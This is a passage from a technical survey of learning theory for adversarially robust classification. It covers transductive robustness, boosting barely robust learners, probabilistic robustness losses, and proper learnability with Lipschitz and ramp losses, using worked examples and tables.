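The factor of 2 arises because h may err on a fraction OPT of the original test inputs and change its label under perturbation on another fraction OPT. If the best hypothesis fails on 7% of the reference sets, the guarantee approaches 14%, whereas agnostic tolerant learning would require it to approach 7%.

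### Why the result does not carry over to single inputs

An inductive learner, the kind considered in the earlier sections, must output a classifier before it receives any test point. Without an adversary, it can imitate a transductive learner by treating half of its training inputs as the test batch and adding each new input to them. The new input is exchangeable with the others in the batch, so its chance of error equals the average error.

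An adversary breaks this symmetry. Let r = 1 and let D be uniform on the inputs 10, 20, 30, ..., 10N for some very large N, all with label 1. H contains the constant classifier 1 and, for each k from 1 to N, a classifier hₖ that gives label 0 only to the interval from 10k − 0.5 to 10k + 1.5. Suppose the new input 10k is not in the sample and the adversary moves it to 10k + 0.5. Then hₖ gives label 0 to the entire ball around the new point and label 1 to the balls around all sample points. It passes both tests, so the learner may choose it and mislabel the new point.

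In a real batch, the adversary can shift all n points by 0.5, but the learner picks only one hypothesis. Whichever hₖ it picks errs only on the copies of 10k. The transductive guarantee allows a few errors per batch, and an adversary that attacks a single known point can ensure an error there.

The transductive learner is proper, although inductive learners must still be improper in this setting, as Montasser and colleagues point out. They find this unsurprising because a transductive learner has to label only finitely many points. If its labels are wrong on a fraction ε of the batch, it can switch to the closest labelling that H can produce, which in the realizable case is wrong on at most a fraction 2ε.

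An inductive learner can always label a batch one point at a time, so the rates of Hanneke and Shaeiri now also apply to transductive learning, with U itself as the benchmark. The 2021 learner still has the advantages of searching H only once and tolerating perturbed training inputs.

### Boosting a barely robust learner

In *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) use U⁻¹(U) for a different purpose. They observe that trained networks often classify ordinary images well but withstand perturbations on only some of them. At the time, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was about 66% for the small images of CIFAR-10 and 38% for ImageNet. They ask whether calling a learner with this weakness repeatedly can produce a classifier that is robust almost everywhere.

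A barely robust learner must output an h with a small ordinary error that gives a single label to all of U⁻¹(U)(x) for at least a fraction β of the inputs x. Here β may be far below 1/2. Above 1/2, robustness on U(x) is enough for ordinary boosting, because a majority of the classifiers can be right at every perturbation. Below 1/2, a majority vote no longer helps, and Blum and colleagues replace it with a cascade:

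1. Each classifier h answers at z only if it gives all of U⁻¹(z) the same label. Otherwise it abstains.
2. After each round, the learner keeps only the training examples on which the adversary can force every classifier so far to abstain. It trains the next classifier on these.
3. At prediction time, the first classifier that does not abstain determines the label.

When h answers at a perturbation z of x, its answer is h(x), because x lies in U⁻¹(z). The adversary can therefore make h abstain but cannot make it answer with another label. If h is constant on U⁻¹(U)(x), the adversary cannot force an abstention either.

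For example, let r = 1 and let D put probability 1/2 on each of −1.5 with label 0 and 1.5 with label 1. Suppose the first classifier is the threshold at −0.5. It gives label 1 to every point within distance 2 of 1.5 but gives both labels within distance 2 of −1.5, so β = 1/2. In the cascade, it outputs 1 at 0.5 and above, outputs 0 below −1.5, and abstains in between. The second round receives only the input −1.5 and can return the constant classifier 0. The cascade is then correct on both perturbation sets.

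Each round leaves at most a fraction 1 − β of the remaining inputs without a robust classifier. If every classifier has ordinary error at most ε₀ on the inputs it was trained for, the robust risk after T rounds is at most

ε₀/β + (1 − β)^T.

With β = 0.1, reaching a robust risk of 10% takes 30 rounds, each with an ordinary error ε₀ of at most 0.5%. The learner needs about 1,200 times as many examples as one call uses, because it discards more and more of them. With a second layer of ordinary boosting, ε₀ can be as large as β/6, or about 1.7% here, however small the target risk is.

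The number of calls does not depend on the dimension, although the barely robust learner's own sample size might. This differs from the usual tolerant learning because Blum and colleagues assume only that the target classifier is robust on U, and the larger set restricts the learner they boost. In the example, the two reference sets overlap, so no classifier is correct on both, yet boosting succeeds.

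### Whether boosting requires the larger set

Blum and colleagues prove that the requirement on U⁻¹(U) is not excessive. They convert any learner with robust risk ε < 1/4 for U into a barely robust one with β = (1 − ε)/2 and ordinary error at most 2ε. Wherever the robust classifier gives label 1 to all of U(x), the conversion gives label 1 to all of U⁻¹(U)(x). It gives label 0 to everything else. With r = 1, the threshold at 0 gives label 1 to all of U(x) for every x ≥ 1, so the conversion moves the threshold to −1.

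This expansion never overwrites an input that the original classifier robustly labels 0, because that input would have to share a perturbation with one robustly labelled 1, and the classifier can't give the same perturbation both labels. The conversion expands whichever label is more common among the robust inputs, which guarantees about half of them. A class is therefore robustly learnable for U exactly when it is barely robustly learnable for U⁻¹(U).

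Robustness on U(x) for half of the inputs is not enough. The counterexample has infinitely many pairs of inputs, one with label 1 and one with label 0, and the two inputs in each pair share one perturbation. All hypotheses agree on the inputs themselves, but every possible labeling of the shared perturbations comes from some hypothesis. In the realizable case, only the input whose label matches that of the shared perturbation can appear in the data. A learner that guesses the labels of the shared perturbations at random makes no ordinary errors and is robust on half of the inputs on average. No learner can do better than guess on pairs it has not seen, so none can guarantee a robust risk below 1/2.

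The proof establishes the fraction 1/2 only on average, while the definition requires it with high probability. For example, if D has a single input, random guessing is robust on all of D or none of it. A learner that also memorizes the pairs in its sample satisfies the definition for any β below 1/2. The class must have infinite VC dimension, because every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable.

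For neural networks, Blum and colleagues suggest training a network for radius 2r, then training the next one on the examples where the previous network is not robust at that radius. They leave open whether adversarial training would keep making progress on these harder examples. Prediction is also demanding, because it requires checking whether each network's label is constant on a whole ball. The theory covers only the realizable case.

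### Can an inductive learner avoid the dimension?

Montasser and colleagues asked in 2021 whether inductive learners could achieve similar guarantees if they compete only with U⁻¹(U). In 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues asked the question for γ = 1, where their bounds still grow with p.

Their covering argument cannot remove this dependence. At γ = 1 the smoothing balls have radius r, so one ball covers U(x). But the proof has to cover V(x), because the adversary can move x to the edge of U(x), and the smoothing ball there extends to distance 2r from x. V(x) has 2^p times the volume of U(x), so covering it takes at least 2^p balls, and the logarithm of this number contributes the factor p. The transductive learner doesn't need a cover because the adversary has already chosen a point, and only the ball around that point matters.

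The tolerant bound of Montasser and colleagues from April 2025 also grows with p in Euclidean space, so it does not resolve the question. The 2026 bounds resolve it for the sample size, but only with large votes. It appears to be open whether a learner that calls RERM only once can also avoid dependence on the dimension.

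## Robustness to most perturbations

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposed probabilistic robustness, which weakens the loss instead of the benchmark. Its premise is that a few rare perturbations account for most of the drawbacks of worst-case training, and it cites evidence that adversarial examples occupy regions of small volume. Similarly, control engineers sometimes require a design to meet its constraints with high probability instead of always.

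### The loss at a single input

The ρ-probabilistic loss of h at (x, y) is 1 if h mislabels more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations drawn from the chosen distribution μₓ, and 0 otherwise.

For example, let μₓ be uniform on the disc of radius 1 around x in the plane. Suppose h labels x correctly, but its decision boundary is a straight line at distance 0.5 from x. The line cuts off a fraction

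(arccos 0.5 − 0.5 · √(1 − 0.5²))/π ≈ 0.196

of the disc. The ordinary loss at x is 0, the robust loss is 1, and the average loss over random perturbations is 0.196. The probabilistic loss is 1 for ρ = 0.1 and 0 for ρ = 0.2.

This calculation depends heavily on the dimension. A hyperplane boundary at the same distance from x cuts off 4.1% of a ten-dimensional ball but less than 10⁻⁴⁰ of a 784-dimensional one, because a random perturbation in high dimensions almost never moves far in any fixed direction.

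Two earlier proposals also lie between the average and the worst case, one using an L^q norm of the loss over the perturbations and the other a soft maximum. Robey and colleagues prefer ρ because it is the share of perturbations a classifier may get wrong, whereas the parameters of the other two have no such direct interpretation.

### As ρ approaches zero

Lowering ρ makes the loss stricter. At ρ = 0, the loss is 1 exactly when the mislabelled perturbations have positive probability. This is the essential supremum of the ordinary loss over the perturbations, excluding sets of probability zero, whereas the robust loss is the true supremum. If the only mislabelled perturbation is a single point of probability zero, the robust loss is 1, but the probabilistic loss is 0 even at ρ = 0.

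How much this matters depends on μₓ. If U(x) consists of 1,000 equally likely points, every ρ below 0.001 gives exactly the robust loss, but if μₓ is uniform on a ball, no value of ρ is guaranteed to give it.

When the learner may choose any classifier, the two losses can have the same minimum risk, because the learner can remove errors of probability zero. A proper learner doesn't have this freedom, so for some classes, such as the one used to rule out proper tolerant learning, the two problems differ sharply even at ρ = 0.

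### Why ρ = 1/2 is not the average

At ρ = 1/2, the probabilistic loss is a median of the losses, which can differ from their average even when the perturbation distribution μₓ is symmetric. Robey and colleagues claim that the two are equal if μₓ is symmetric, meaning that its mean and median coincide, but this confuses the distribution of the perturbations with the distribution of the losses. In the disc example, the loss is 1 with probability 0.196 and 0 otherwise, so its median is 0 and its mean is 0.196.

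A classifier that labels consecutive unit intervals of the line alternately 0 and 1 shows how large the difference can be. With r = 1, every perturbation set has length 2, and exactly half of it gets each label. So whichever label is correct, the average loss is 1/2 at every input, while the probabilistic loss at ρ = 1/2 is zero.

For a linear classifier, ρ = 1/2 gives the ordinary loss, because the classifier mislabels more than half of a ball only if the centre is on the wrong side of the boundary. Later work does not always use a threshold. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for image classifiers, defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that a random perturbation leaves the predicted label unchanged. Averaged over inputs, this is an average-case measure of whether the label stays the same, not whether it is correct.

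### The cost in a Gaussian model

Robey and colleagues analyse how much accuracy a classifier loses when it must be robust, using a standard model with two classes. Inputs with label 1 follow a Gaussian distribution centred at a point c, and inputs with label 0 follow one centred at −c, both with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The perturbations are uniform on a Euclidean ball of radius r < |c|. For every ρ from 0 to 1/2, they derive the linear classifier with the smallest probabilistic risk.

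The derivation replaces r with a smaller radius. Let r_ρ be the distance from the centre of the ball at which a flat cut removes a fraction ρ of its volume. A linear classifier mislabels more than this fraction exactly when x is on the wrong side of the boundary or less than r_ρ away from it. For linear classifiers, the probabilistic loss at radius r is therefore the robust loss at radius r_ρ, up to inputs at exactly that distance. In high dimension p,

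r_ρ ≈ r · z_ρ/√p,

where z_ρ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ρ. For ρ = 0.01, z_ρ is 2.33.

Let |c| = 2 and r = 1, and suppose the classes are equally common. The best boundary is then the hyperplane midway between the centres, whatever ρ is. It has an ordinary error of 2.3% and a worst-case risk of 15.9% in every dimension. The probabilistic risk lies between the two and depends on p:

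| Dimension p | r_ρ for ρ = 0.01 | Risk for ρ = 0.01 | Risk for ρ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 8.6% | 14.4% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| 784 | 0.083 | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| 3,072 | 0.042 | 2.5% | 2.8% |

For any fixed ρ > 0, the gap between the best probabilistic risk and the smallest ordinary error shrinks in proportion to 1/√p, but at ρ = 0 it does not shrink. The analysis covers only linear classifiers. However, for ρ < 1/2, no classifier of any kind can have a probabilistic risk below the smallest ordinary error, because no classifier can have zero loss at the same input for both labels. In 784 dimensions, the best possible risk for ρ = 0.01 therefore lies between 2.3% and 2.8%.

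The gap vanishes as the dimension grows because the requirement becomes weaker, though Robey and colleagues describe this as a blessing of high dimensions. To withstand 99% of the perturbations of size up to 1 in 784 dimensions, a linear classifier only has to withstand every perturbation of size up to 0.083. An adversary with radius 1 still causes an error on 15.9% of inputs. The result also assumes that r stays fixed as p grows. If r grew in proportion to √p, r_ρ would not shrink.

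When the classes are equally common, the same classifier is optimal for every ρ, so robustness does not reduce ordinary accuracy. But if 90% of the inputs have label 1, the classifier with the smallest worst-case risk has an ordinary error of 1.9%, compared with 1.2% for the most accurate classifier. For ρ = 0.01 and p = 784, the best probabilistically robust classifier also has an ordinary error of 1.2%.

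Linear regression gives a similar result when the inputs are standard Gaussian, the target is θ₀·x plus Gaussian noise, and the loss is the squared error. For a loss with more than two values, the probabilistic version is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. If θ₀ has length 1, the noise has variance 1 and the ball has radius 0.5, the smallest ordinary risk is 1 and the smallest worst-case risk is about 1.76. In 784 dimensions with ρ = 0.01, the predictor θ₀ has a probabilistic risk of about 1.07. The gap between the probabilistic and ordinary risks again shrinks in proportion to 1/√p as the dimension p grows, provided that the length of θ₀ stays bounded.

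### A class with a lower sample complexity

Robey and colleagues prove their sample-complexity result for a class they construct for the purpose. They start from the 2019 counterexample to proper learning and give each isolated error a small positive volume. For a chosen level ρ₀ < 1/2, the class has n = ⌈log₂(1/ρ₀)⌉ + 1 training points, and each error region fills at most a fraction ρ₀/n of a ball. For ρ₀ = 0.01, there are 8 training points and 256 hypotheses, and each ball contains 128 error regions, each filling at most 0.125% of the ball.

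At ρ = 0, every error region counts, and the loss class shatters all 8 training points. Robey and colleagues conclude that learning requires on the order of log(1/ρ₀)/ε² examples. For ρ between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀, no hypothesis has enough errors in any ball for them to count, and learning requires only on the order of 1/ε² examples, as in ordinary learning.

Their proof shows that in this range, except possibly at exactly ρ = 1 − ρ₀, all 256 hypotheses have the same loss on every example, namely 0 if the label is 1 and 1 if the label is 0. A learner can therefore output any of them without seeing data. Order 1/ε² examples are still necessary only because the proposition defines sample complexity by how well the smallest average loss on the sample estimates the best risk.

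The advantage over worst-case learning is also smaller than it seemed in 2022. The two bounds differ by a factor of order log(1/ρ₀), although Robey and colleagues call the advantage exponential. The loss class at ρ = 0 has VC dimension 8 for ρ₀ = 0.01 and 21 for ρ₀ = 10⁻⁶. This factor applies to learners that minimize the average robust loss over the hypothesis class. The hypothesis class has VC dimension 1, so the agnostic rate of Hanneke and Shaeiri now gives an improper learner order 1/ε² in the worst case too, at a fixed confidence level.

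### Which claims are general

The proposition is that, for each ρ₀, some class has these properties. The introduction of the 2022 paper omits the restriction to "some class", as does Robey's 2025 thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, which describes the sample complexity of probabilistically robust learning as "the same as ERM".

That statement does not hold for all classes, and it can fail when the error regions are larger. For example, with 7 training points, each ball can contain 64 disjoint regions that each fill 1.5% of it, so every subset of the training points can have its own hypothesis, as in the 2019 construction. The class has VC dimension 1, but at ρ = 0.01 every region is large enough to count, so the loss class shatters all 7 points. The problem can become worse when regions overlap, and *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*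 proves that proper learning can fail altogether at a positive ρ.

For every class H, the probabilistic loss never exceeds the robust loss and never increases with ρ, so the best probabilistic risk in H is at most the best robust risk. The vanishing-gap result covers only two Gaussian models with linear predictors and perturbations drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball of fixed radius.

### Misclassified inputs with zero loss

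Unlike the robust loss, the probabilistic loss can be zero on an input x that the classifier h mislabels, a flaw that Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) point out in *It begins with a boundary*. Under a uniform distribution, the single point x has probability zero, so h's prediction there does not affect the loss. For example, if h mislabels x and a thin spike around it that fills 0.5% of U(x), the probabilistic loss with ρ = 0.01 is still 0.

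Bungert and colleagues found that this flaw occurs in practice, though rarely. They took the CIFAR-10 images that a probabilistically trained network misclassified and tested 100 random perturbations of each. The network misclassified all 100 for the vast majority of these images, but for a few it labelled most perturbations correctly.

Their remedy is to take the larger of the ordinary loss and the probabilistic loss. An input now counts as an error if h mislabels either x itself or more than a fraction ρ of its perturbations. The modified risk is the sum of two parts:

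- the ordinary error rate;
- the probability that h labels x correctly but mislabels more than a fraction ρ of its perturbations.

The second part comes only from inputs near the decision boundary. Bungert and colleagues interpret it as a measure of the boundary's size, or perimeter. Learning with the modified loss is then ordinary learning with a penalty for large boundaries. Worst-case risk has the same structure, with a penalty for every correctly labelled input within distance r of the boundary.

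They make this precise for small radii, assuming a smooth boundary and continuous densities. As r shrinks, the penalty divided by r approaches a constant times the boundary's area, weighted by the data density. For uniform perturbations, the constant is 1 at ρ = 0, as in the worst case, and 0 for ρ ≥ 1/2. In between, it equals r_ρ/r, because a smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales. For ρ = 0.01 in 784 dimensions, the constant is 0.083, so the penalty is about a twelfth of the worst-case one. The weakening in the Gaussian model therefore occurs for every smooth boundary when the radius is small.

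For the worst-case loss, *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) proves the stronger result that, as the radius shrinks, adversarial training converges to a smallest-perimeter solution of the ordinary problem. Bungert and colleagues did not prove this for the probabilistic loss, but they report in a later version of their paper that Rachel Morris and Ryan Murray extended such results to the probabilistic setting in 2024.

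### Whether a best classifier exists

A risk may have a greatest lower bound that no classifier attains. Earlier work showed that a best classifier exists for the worst-case loss when the learner may use any measurable classifier and the perturbation sets are open balls. Bungert and colleagues could not prove this for either the original or the modified form of the probabilistic loss with a hard threshold at ρ.

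A one-dimensional version of their example shows where the usual proof fails. Let r = 1 and ρ = 0.18, and let D put probability 1/2 on −0.8 with label 0 and 1/2 on 0.8 with label 1. The two perturbation sets overlap between −0.2 and 0.2, which is 20% of each set. A classifier that gives each label half of the overlap, whether it divides the overlap at 0 or into many thin stripes, mislabels only 10% of each set. Since 10% is less than ρ, the classifier has zero loss.

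As the stripes become thinner, these optimal classifiers approach a limit that assigns the value 1/2 to the entire overlap, so the limit is not a classifier. Rounding it gives the whole overlap to one label, so one of the inputs has 20% of its perturbations mislabelled and a loss of 1. A proof that takes the limit of better and better classifiers may therefore end up with one that isn't optimal, even though an optimal classifier exists in this example, since the threshold at 0 has zero risk.

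The difficulty disappears if the loss rises gradually, as min(t/ρ, 1) when h mislabels a fraction t of the perturbations, instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at t = ρ. For the 0–1 loss, this is the conditional value at risk, which the training algorithm of Robey and colleagues minimizes because it is easier to optimize. Dividing the overlap equally now gives a loss of 0.10/0.18 ≈ 0.56 at each input, so the risk is 0.56. Giving the entire overlap to one label gives a loss of 1 at one input and 0 at the other, so the risk is 0.5. Rounding the limit therefore no longer makes the classifier worse.

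Bungert and colleagues prove that a best classifier exists whenever the loss is a concave, nondecreasing function of t, with or without their modification. They also prove that one exists for the hard threshold if classifiers may output any number between 0 and 1. That result covers neural networks with continuous activations and bounded weights.

### What the limits recover

The gradual loss also links probabilistic robustness to worst-case robustness. Under mild conditions, which uniform perturbations from Euclidean balls satisfy, the smallest risk over all classifiers approaches the smallest worst-case risk as ρ approaches 0. However, the classifiers that achieve the smallest risk may not be robust in the worst case.

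Bungert and colleagues give an example with three inputs and r = 1. The inputs 0 and 0.8 have label 0, and the input 2.2 has label 1. Their probabilities are 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. The perturbation sets of 0.8 and 2.2 overlap, so no classifier can be correct on all of both sets. The smallest worst-case risk is 1/5, reached by allowing errors only in the perturbation set of 0.8, the less probable input. A classifier that assigns label 1 to the perturbation set of 2.2 and to the single point 0.8, and label 0 everywhere else, also has a probabilistic risk of 1/5 in the limit ρ = 0, with or without the modification. But its worst-case risk is 3/5, because an adversary can move the input 0 to 0.8.

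To solve this, Bungert and colleagues suggest a different μₓ, which draws the perturbation from the uniform distribution half of the time and otherwise from the data that fall within U(x). For the input 0, a random perturbation then equals 0.8 with probability 1/6, so the isolated error counts. With this choice, if the best classifiers converge to a classifier as ρ approaches 0, the limit minimizes the worst-case risk, apart from differences of probability zero.

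The original and modified losses also differ when ρ is large. The formula min(t/ρ, 1) allows ρ to exceed 1. As ρ grows, the original loss approaches zero for every classifier, so it eventually no longer separates good classifiers from bad ones. The modified risk instead approaches the ordinary error rate.

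## Which probabilistic losses allow proper learning

Robey and colleagues showed that some classes need fewer examples under the ρ-probabilistic loss than under the worst-case loss. In *Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) proved that finite VC dimension does not guarantee proper learnability under the ρ-loss. For every 0 ≤ ρ < 1, there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn. The proof uses ordinary perturbations, drawn uniformly from a norm ball of the same radius at every input.

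The failure depends on the loss jumping from 0 to 1 at ρ. Proper learning becomes possible if the loss rises gradually, or if the competing hypotheses must meet a slightly stricter level than the learner. The same three researchers published an extended version in 2023 as *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*.

### A shared region that fills the limit

If the isolated errors in the 2019 counterexample are enlarged until each fills more than a fraction ρ of the ball, fewer than 1/ρ of them fit, so the counterexample works only for small training sets. For ρ = 0.01, it works for 7 training points but not for 8.

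Raman and colleagues avoid this limit by letting all hypotheses err on one shared region near each training point. This region fills exactly a fraction ρ of the ball. The loss is still 0, because it becomes 1 only when the errors fill more than that fraction, so any additional error, however small, changes it to 1.

Two training points on a line are enough to show the construction. Let c₁ and c₂ have label 1, let r = 1 and ρ = 0.1, and place the points so far apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. Each set is an interval of length 2. Inside it, choose a shared interval S of length 0.2, which is 10% of the set, and two small intervals A and B of length 0.02, which are 1% each. The three intervals do not overlap. Four hypotheses give label 0 to the intervals listed here and label 1 to everything else:

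| Hypothesis | Errors near c₁ | Errors near c₂ | ρ-loss at c₁ | ρ-loss at c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | S₁ (10%) | S₂ (10%) | 0 | 0 |
| h₁₀ | S₁ and A₁ (11%) | S₂ (10%) | 1 | 0 |
| h₀₁ | S₁ (10%) | S₂ and A₂ (11%) | 0 | 1 |
| h₁₁ | S₁ and B₁ (11%) | S₂ and B₂ (11%) | 1 | 1 |

The losses take all four patterns on the two examples, so the loss class shatters them. The hypothesis class still has VC dimension 1. All hypotheses agree on the shared intervals, and the small intervals play the same role as the isolated spots in the 2019 class.

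With n training points, each ball needs 2^(n−1) regions. They must fit into the remaining fraction 1 − ρ of the ball, but they can be as small as necessary, so the construction works for every n.

The step from shattering to impossibility follows the 2019 proof. The final class again combines one block for every sample size, and each hypothesis must have loss 1 at the training points of all other blocks. The shared region only brings a hypothesis up to the limit, so Raman and colleagues reserve another region of positive volume in each ball, where every hypothesis from another block errs. The VC dimension remains 1, and no sample size is enough for a proper learner.

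In the 2022 theorem, the noise distribution may depend on ρ. The 2023 theorem uses a single noise distribution for all ρ, although the class still depends on ρ. The 2022 proof already establishes this stronger statement.

### How far the impossibility reaches

At ρ = 0, the construction needs no shared region, because each small error has positive volume and so gives a loss of 1 on its own. Excluding perturbations of probability zero is therefore not enough to make proper learning possible in general.

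The theorem also covers ρ = 0.99, where a classifier may mislabel 99% of the perturbations of an input without any loss. An improper learner needs no data for ρ > 1/2, because it can output very thin stripes with alternating labels, like the unit intervals that gave zero loss at ρ = 1/2. A proper learner cannot do this, and the hypotheses in its class may all be close to the limit on mislabeled perturbations.

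The difficulty in the example arises only when ρ is at least 0.10 but less than 0.11. All four hypotheses mislabel between 10% and 11% of each ball. For ρ = 0.11 they all have zero loss at both points, and for ρ = 0.099 they all have loss 1, so in either case the learner can output any of them. The range is narrower in larger blocks because more regions must share the same volume.

The construction also needs infinitely many perturbations. If the noise at each input takes at most k values, a hypothesis's ρ-loss depends only on how it labels the corresponding perturbations. The counting argument for finitely many perturbations therefore applies, and minimizing the average ρ-loss on the sample gives a proper learner for every ρ, with the same sample size as RERM.

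### Losses that change gradually

The ρ-loss is a step function of t, the fraction of the perturbations of x that h mislabels. In the example, the loss changes by 1 when t goes from 0.10 to 0.11, and a smaller change in t would have the same effect.

A loss is Lipschitz in t, with constant L, if changing t by s never changes the loss by more than L·s. Raman and colleagues proved that every class of finite VC dimension is properly learnable under any such loss. The learner is ERM for this loss, and it needs on the order of

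(d · L² · ln(L/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε²

examples. Their statement uses the average label over the perturbations instead of t, with labels −1 and 1, which halves L. The following table gives the constant for several losses, including the hinge and squared losses common in machine learning:

| Loss | Formula | L | L² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | t | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge loss | 2t | 2 | 4 |
| Squared loss | 4t² | 8 | 64 |
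| Gradual loss, ρ = 0.1 | min(t/ρ, 1) | 10 | 100 |
| Gradual loss, ρ = 0.01 | min(t/ρ, 1) | 100 | 10,000 |
| ρ-loss | 1 if t > ρ, otherwise 0 | none | none |

Exactly minimizing the gradual loss, the conditional value at risk, therefore has a guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, but exactly minimizing the ρ-loss does not.

The Lipschitz condition is sufficient for proper learning but not necessary. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* points out that ERM can learn under the ordinary error, even though this loss depends only on the label of x and is not a Lipschitz function of t.

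### Rademacher complexity and the contraction step

The VC dimension of a loss class is defined only for losses with two values. For gradual losses, the proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random noise. Each of the m examples gets a random sign, +1 or −1. Each function's value on an example is multiplied by that example's sign, and the products are averaged over the examples. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the largest such average over the class.

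A single function has complexity 0, because the random signs cancel on average. A class that can produce every labeling of the m examples with −1 and 1 has complexity 1, because some function always matches all the signs. For thresholds, the complexity is 0.75 on two distinct points, 0.15 on 100 and about 0.016 on 10,000. For a class of VC dimension d, it is at most of order √(d · ln(m/d)/m) for any m points.

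A standard theorem links this quantity to learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss of every hypothesis on the sample differs from its expected loss by at most twice the complexity of the loss class, plus a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/m) for losses between 0 and 1. The proof for Lipschitz losses therefore only has to bound the complexity of the loss class:

1. Replace each hypothesis h by its average label over the perturbations of x. For a given set of signs, the best match that one hypothesis achieves on average over the perturbations cannot exceed the average of the best matches for each draw of the perturbations. Once the perturbations are fixed, H only has to label m fixed points, so its complexity is at most of order √(d · ln(m/d)/m). The class of average labels obeys the same bound.
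2. Apply the loss to these averages. The contraction principle of Ledoux and Talagrand states that a function with Lipschitz constant L multiplies the complexity by at most L. The reason is that differences between hypotheses grow by at most this factor.
3. The complexity of the loss class is then at most of order L · √(d · ln(m/d)/m). Requiring this to be below ε and solving for m gives the sample size above.

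Because of the square root, doubling L requires about four times as many examples. The ρ-loss has no finite L, so the second step gives no bound for it.

Raman and colleagues assume the same noise distribution at every input and leave noise that depends on x for future work. The first step also works for such noise if each of the m perturbations is drawn from its own distribution, so the positive result does not depend on this assumption.

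### The plain average

For the plain average, L is 1 and the sample size is close to that of ordinary learning. This also follows more directly, because the average loss of h equals its ordinary error on the distribution D′ from the analysis of perturb-and-smooth, with perturbations from U(x) instead of V(x). ERM can therefore use one random perturbation per training example, which practitioners call data augmentation, and needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples.

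In some cases, bounding the plain average also bounds the ρ-loss. By Markov's inequality, the probability that t exceeds ρ is at most the average of t divided by ρ. If some hypothesis in H has average loss zero, then on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/(ρε) examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to make the probabilistic risk at most ε. As with perturb-and-smooth, this argument does not extend to the agnostic case.

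### Learning with infinite VC dimension

Averaging can make even a class of infinite VC dimension learnable. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* gives the example of classifiers on the line that output the sign of sin(ωx), one for each number ω. These classifiers can shatter arbitrarily large sets. A perturbation multiplies the input by a random number c between −1 and 1.

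Since sin(−z) = −sin(z), the perturbations c and −c almost always get opposite labels. Every classifier with ω ≠ 0 therefore mislabels exactly half of the perturbations of every x ≠ 0, whatever the correct label is. Averaging leaves only two different functions, one for ω = 0 and one for all other ω, and a small sample is enough to choose between them.

The learner succeeds in this example because almost all hypotheses are equally bad. Learnability only requires the learner to do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in H, whose average loss here may be 1/2.

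### A ramp between two levels

A user who wants the ρ-loss itself, with its clear limit on each input, can relax the benchmark instead. Let ρ′ be a stricter level below ρ. The learner still has to be robust at level ρ, but the competing hypotheses have to be robust at level ρ′:

R_ρ(ĥ) ≤ inf R_ρ′(h) + ε.

This is the probabilistic counterpart of tolerant learning, with a gap between two fractions instead of two radii. For every class of finite VC dimension and every noise distribution, Raman and colleagues obtained a proper learner with a sample size of order

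((d/(ρ−ρ′)²) · ln(1/((ρ−ρ′)ε)) + ln(1/δ))/ε².

The proof connects the levels ρ′ and ρ with a ramp loss, which is 0 for t up to ρ′, rises linearly between ρ′ and ρ, and is 1 from ρ onwards. For every t, the ramp loss is at least the ρ-loss and at most the ρ′-loss. Its Lipschitz constant L is the slope of the rise, 1/(ρ−ρ′). With ρ′ = 0.08 and ρ = 0.1, L is 50. If h mislabels 9% of the perturbations of x, its ρ-loss is 0, its ramp loss is 0.5 and its ρ′-loss is 1.

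In the 2022 version, the learner minimizes the average ramp loss on the sample. The result for Lipschitz losses implies that its expected ramp loss is within ε of the smallest in H. Its risk at level ρ is no larger than its expected ramp loss, and the smallest expected ramp loss in H is no larger than the smallest risk at level ρ′. The learner's risk at level ρ therefore exceeds the smallest risk at level ρ′ in H by at most ε.

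The 2023 version has the same sample size, but its learner minimizes the average ρ′-loss instead. The ramp appears only in the proof, and the learner does not need to know ρ. For example, a user can train at level 0.05 and then apply the guarantee at level 0.06 or 0.1. A larger gap between the two levels requires fewer examples.

The four hypotheses from the example show how the relaxation avoids the impossibility. Every hypothesis mislabels at least 10% of both perturbation sets, so when ρ = 0.1 and ρ′ = 0.09, the best risk at level ρ′ is 1 and any output meets the requirement. If instead ρ′ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.12, the best risk may be zero, but all four hypotheses are robust at level 0.12, so any output still meets the requirement. As with thresholds and tolerance, the learner no longer has to make the exact distinction that caused the impossibility.

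### Sandwich uniform convergence

The 2023 version of the learner relies on a general lemma, which *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* calls sandwich uniform convergence. The lemma involves three losses with values between 0 and 1. The lenient loss ℓ₁ measures the learner's success, the strict loss ℓ₂ defines the benchmark, and a third loss ℓ̃ lies between them for every hypothesis and example. If uniform convergence holds for ℓ̃, minimizing the average of ℓ₂ on the sample gives a hypothesis whose expected ℓ₁ is within ε of the smallest expected ℓ₂ in H.

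Let ĥ be the learner's output and h* a hypothesis with the smallest expected ℓ₂. The proof is a chain of comparisons:

1. The expected ℓ₁ of ĥ is at most its expected ℓ̃, because ℓ₁ ≤ ℓ̃.
2. By uniform convergence, the expected ℓ̃ of ĥ is at most its average on the sample plus ε/2.
3. Since ℓ̃ ≤ ℓ₂, this average is at most the average ℓ₂ of ĥ, which is at most the average ℓ₂ of h* because ĥ minimizes it.
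4. The average ℓ₂ of h* is at most its expected value plus ε/2. Hoeffding's inequality is enough here, because h* is a single hypothesis that does not depend on the sample.

The strict loss itself does not have to converge uniformly. For ĥ, its sample average may be far below its expected value, as happens with the robust loss in the 2019 counterexample. The loss in the middle must exist, but the learner never has to compute it.

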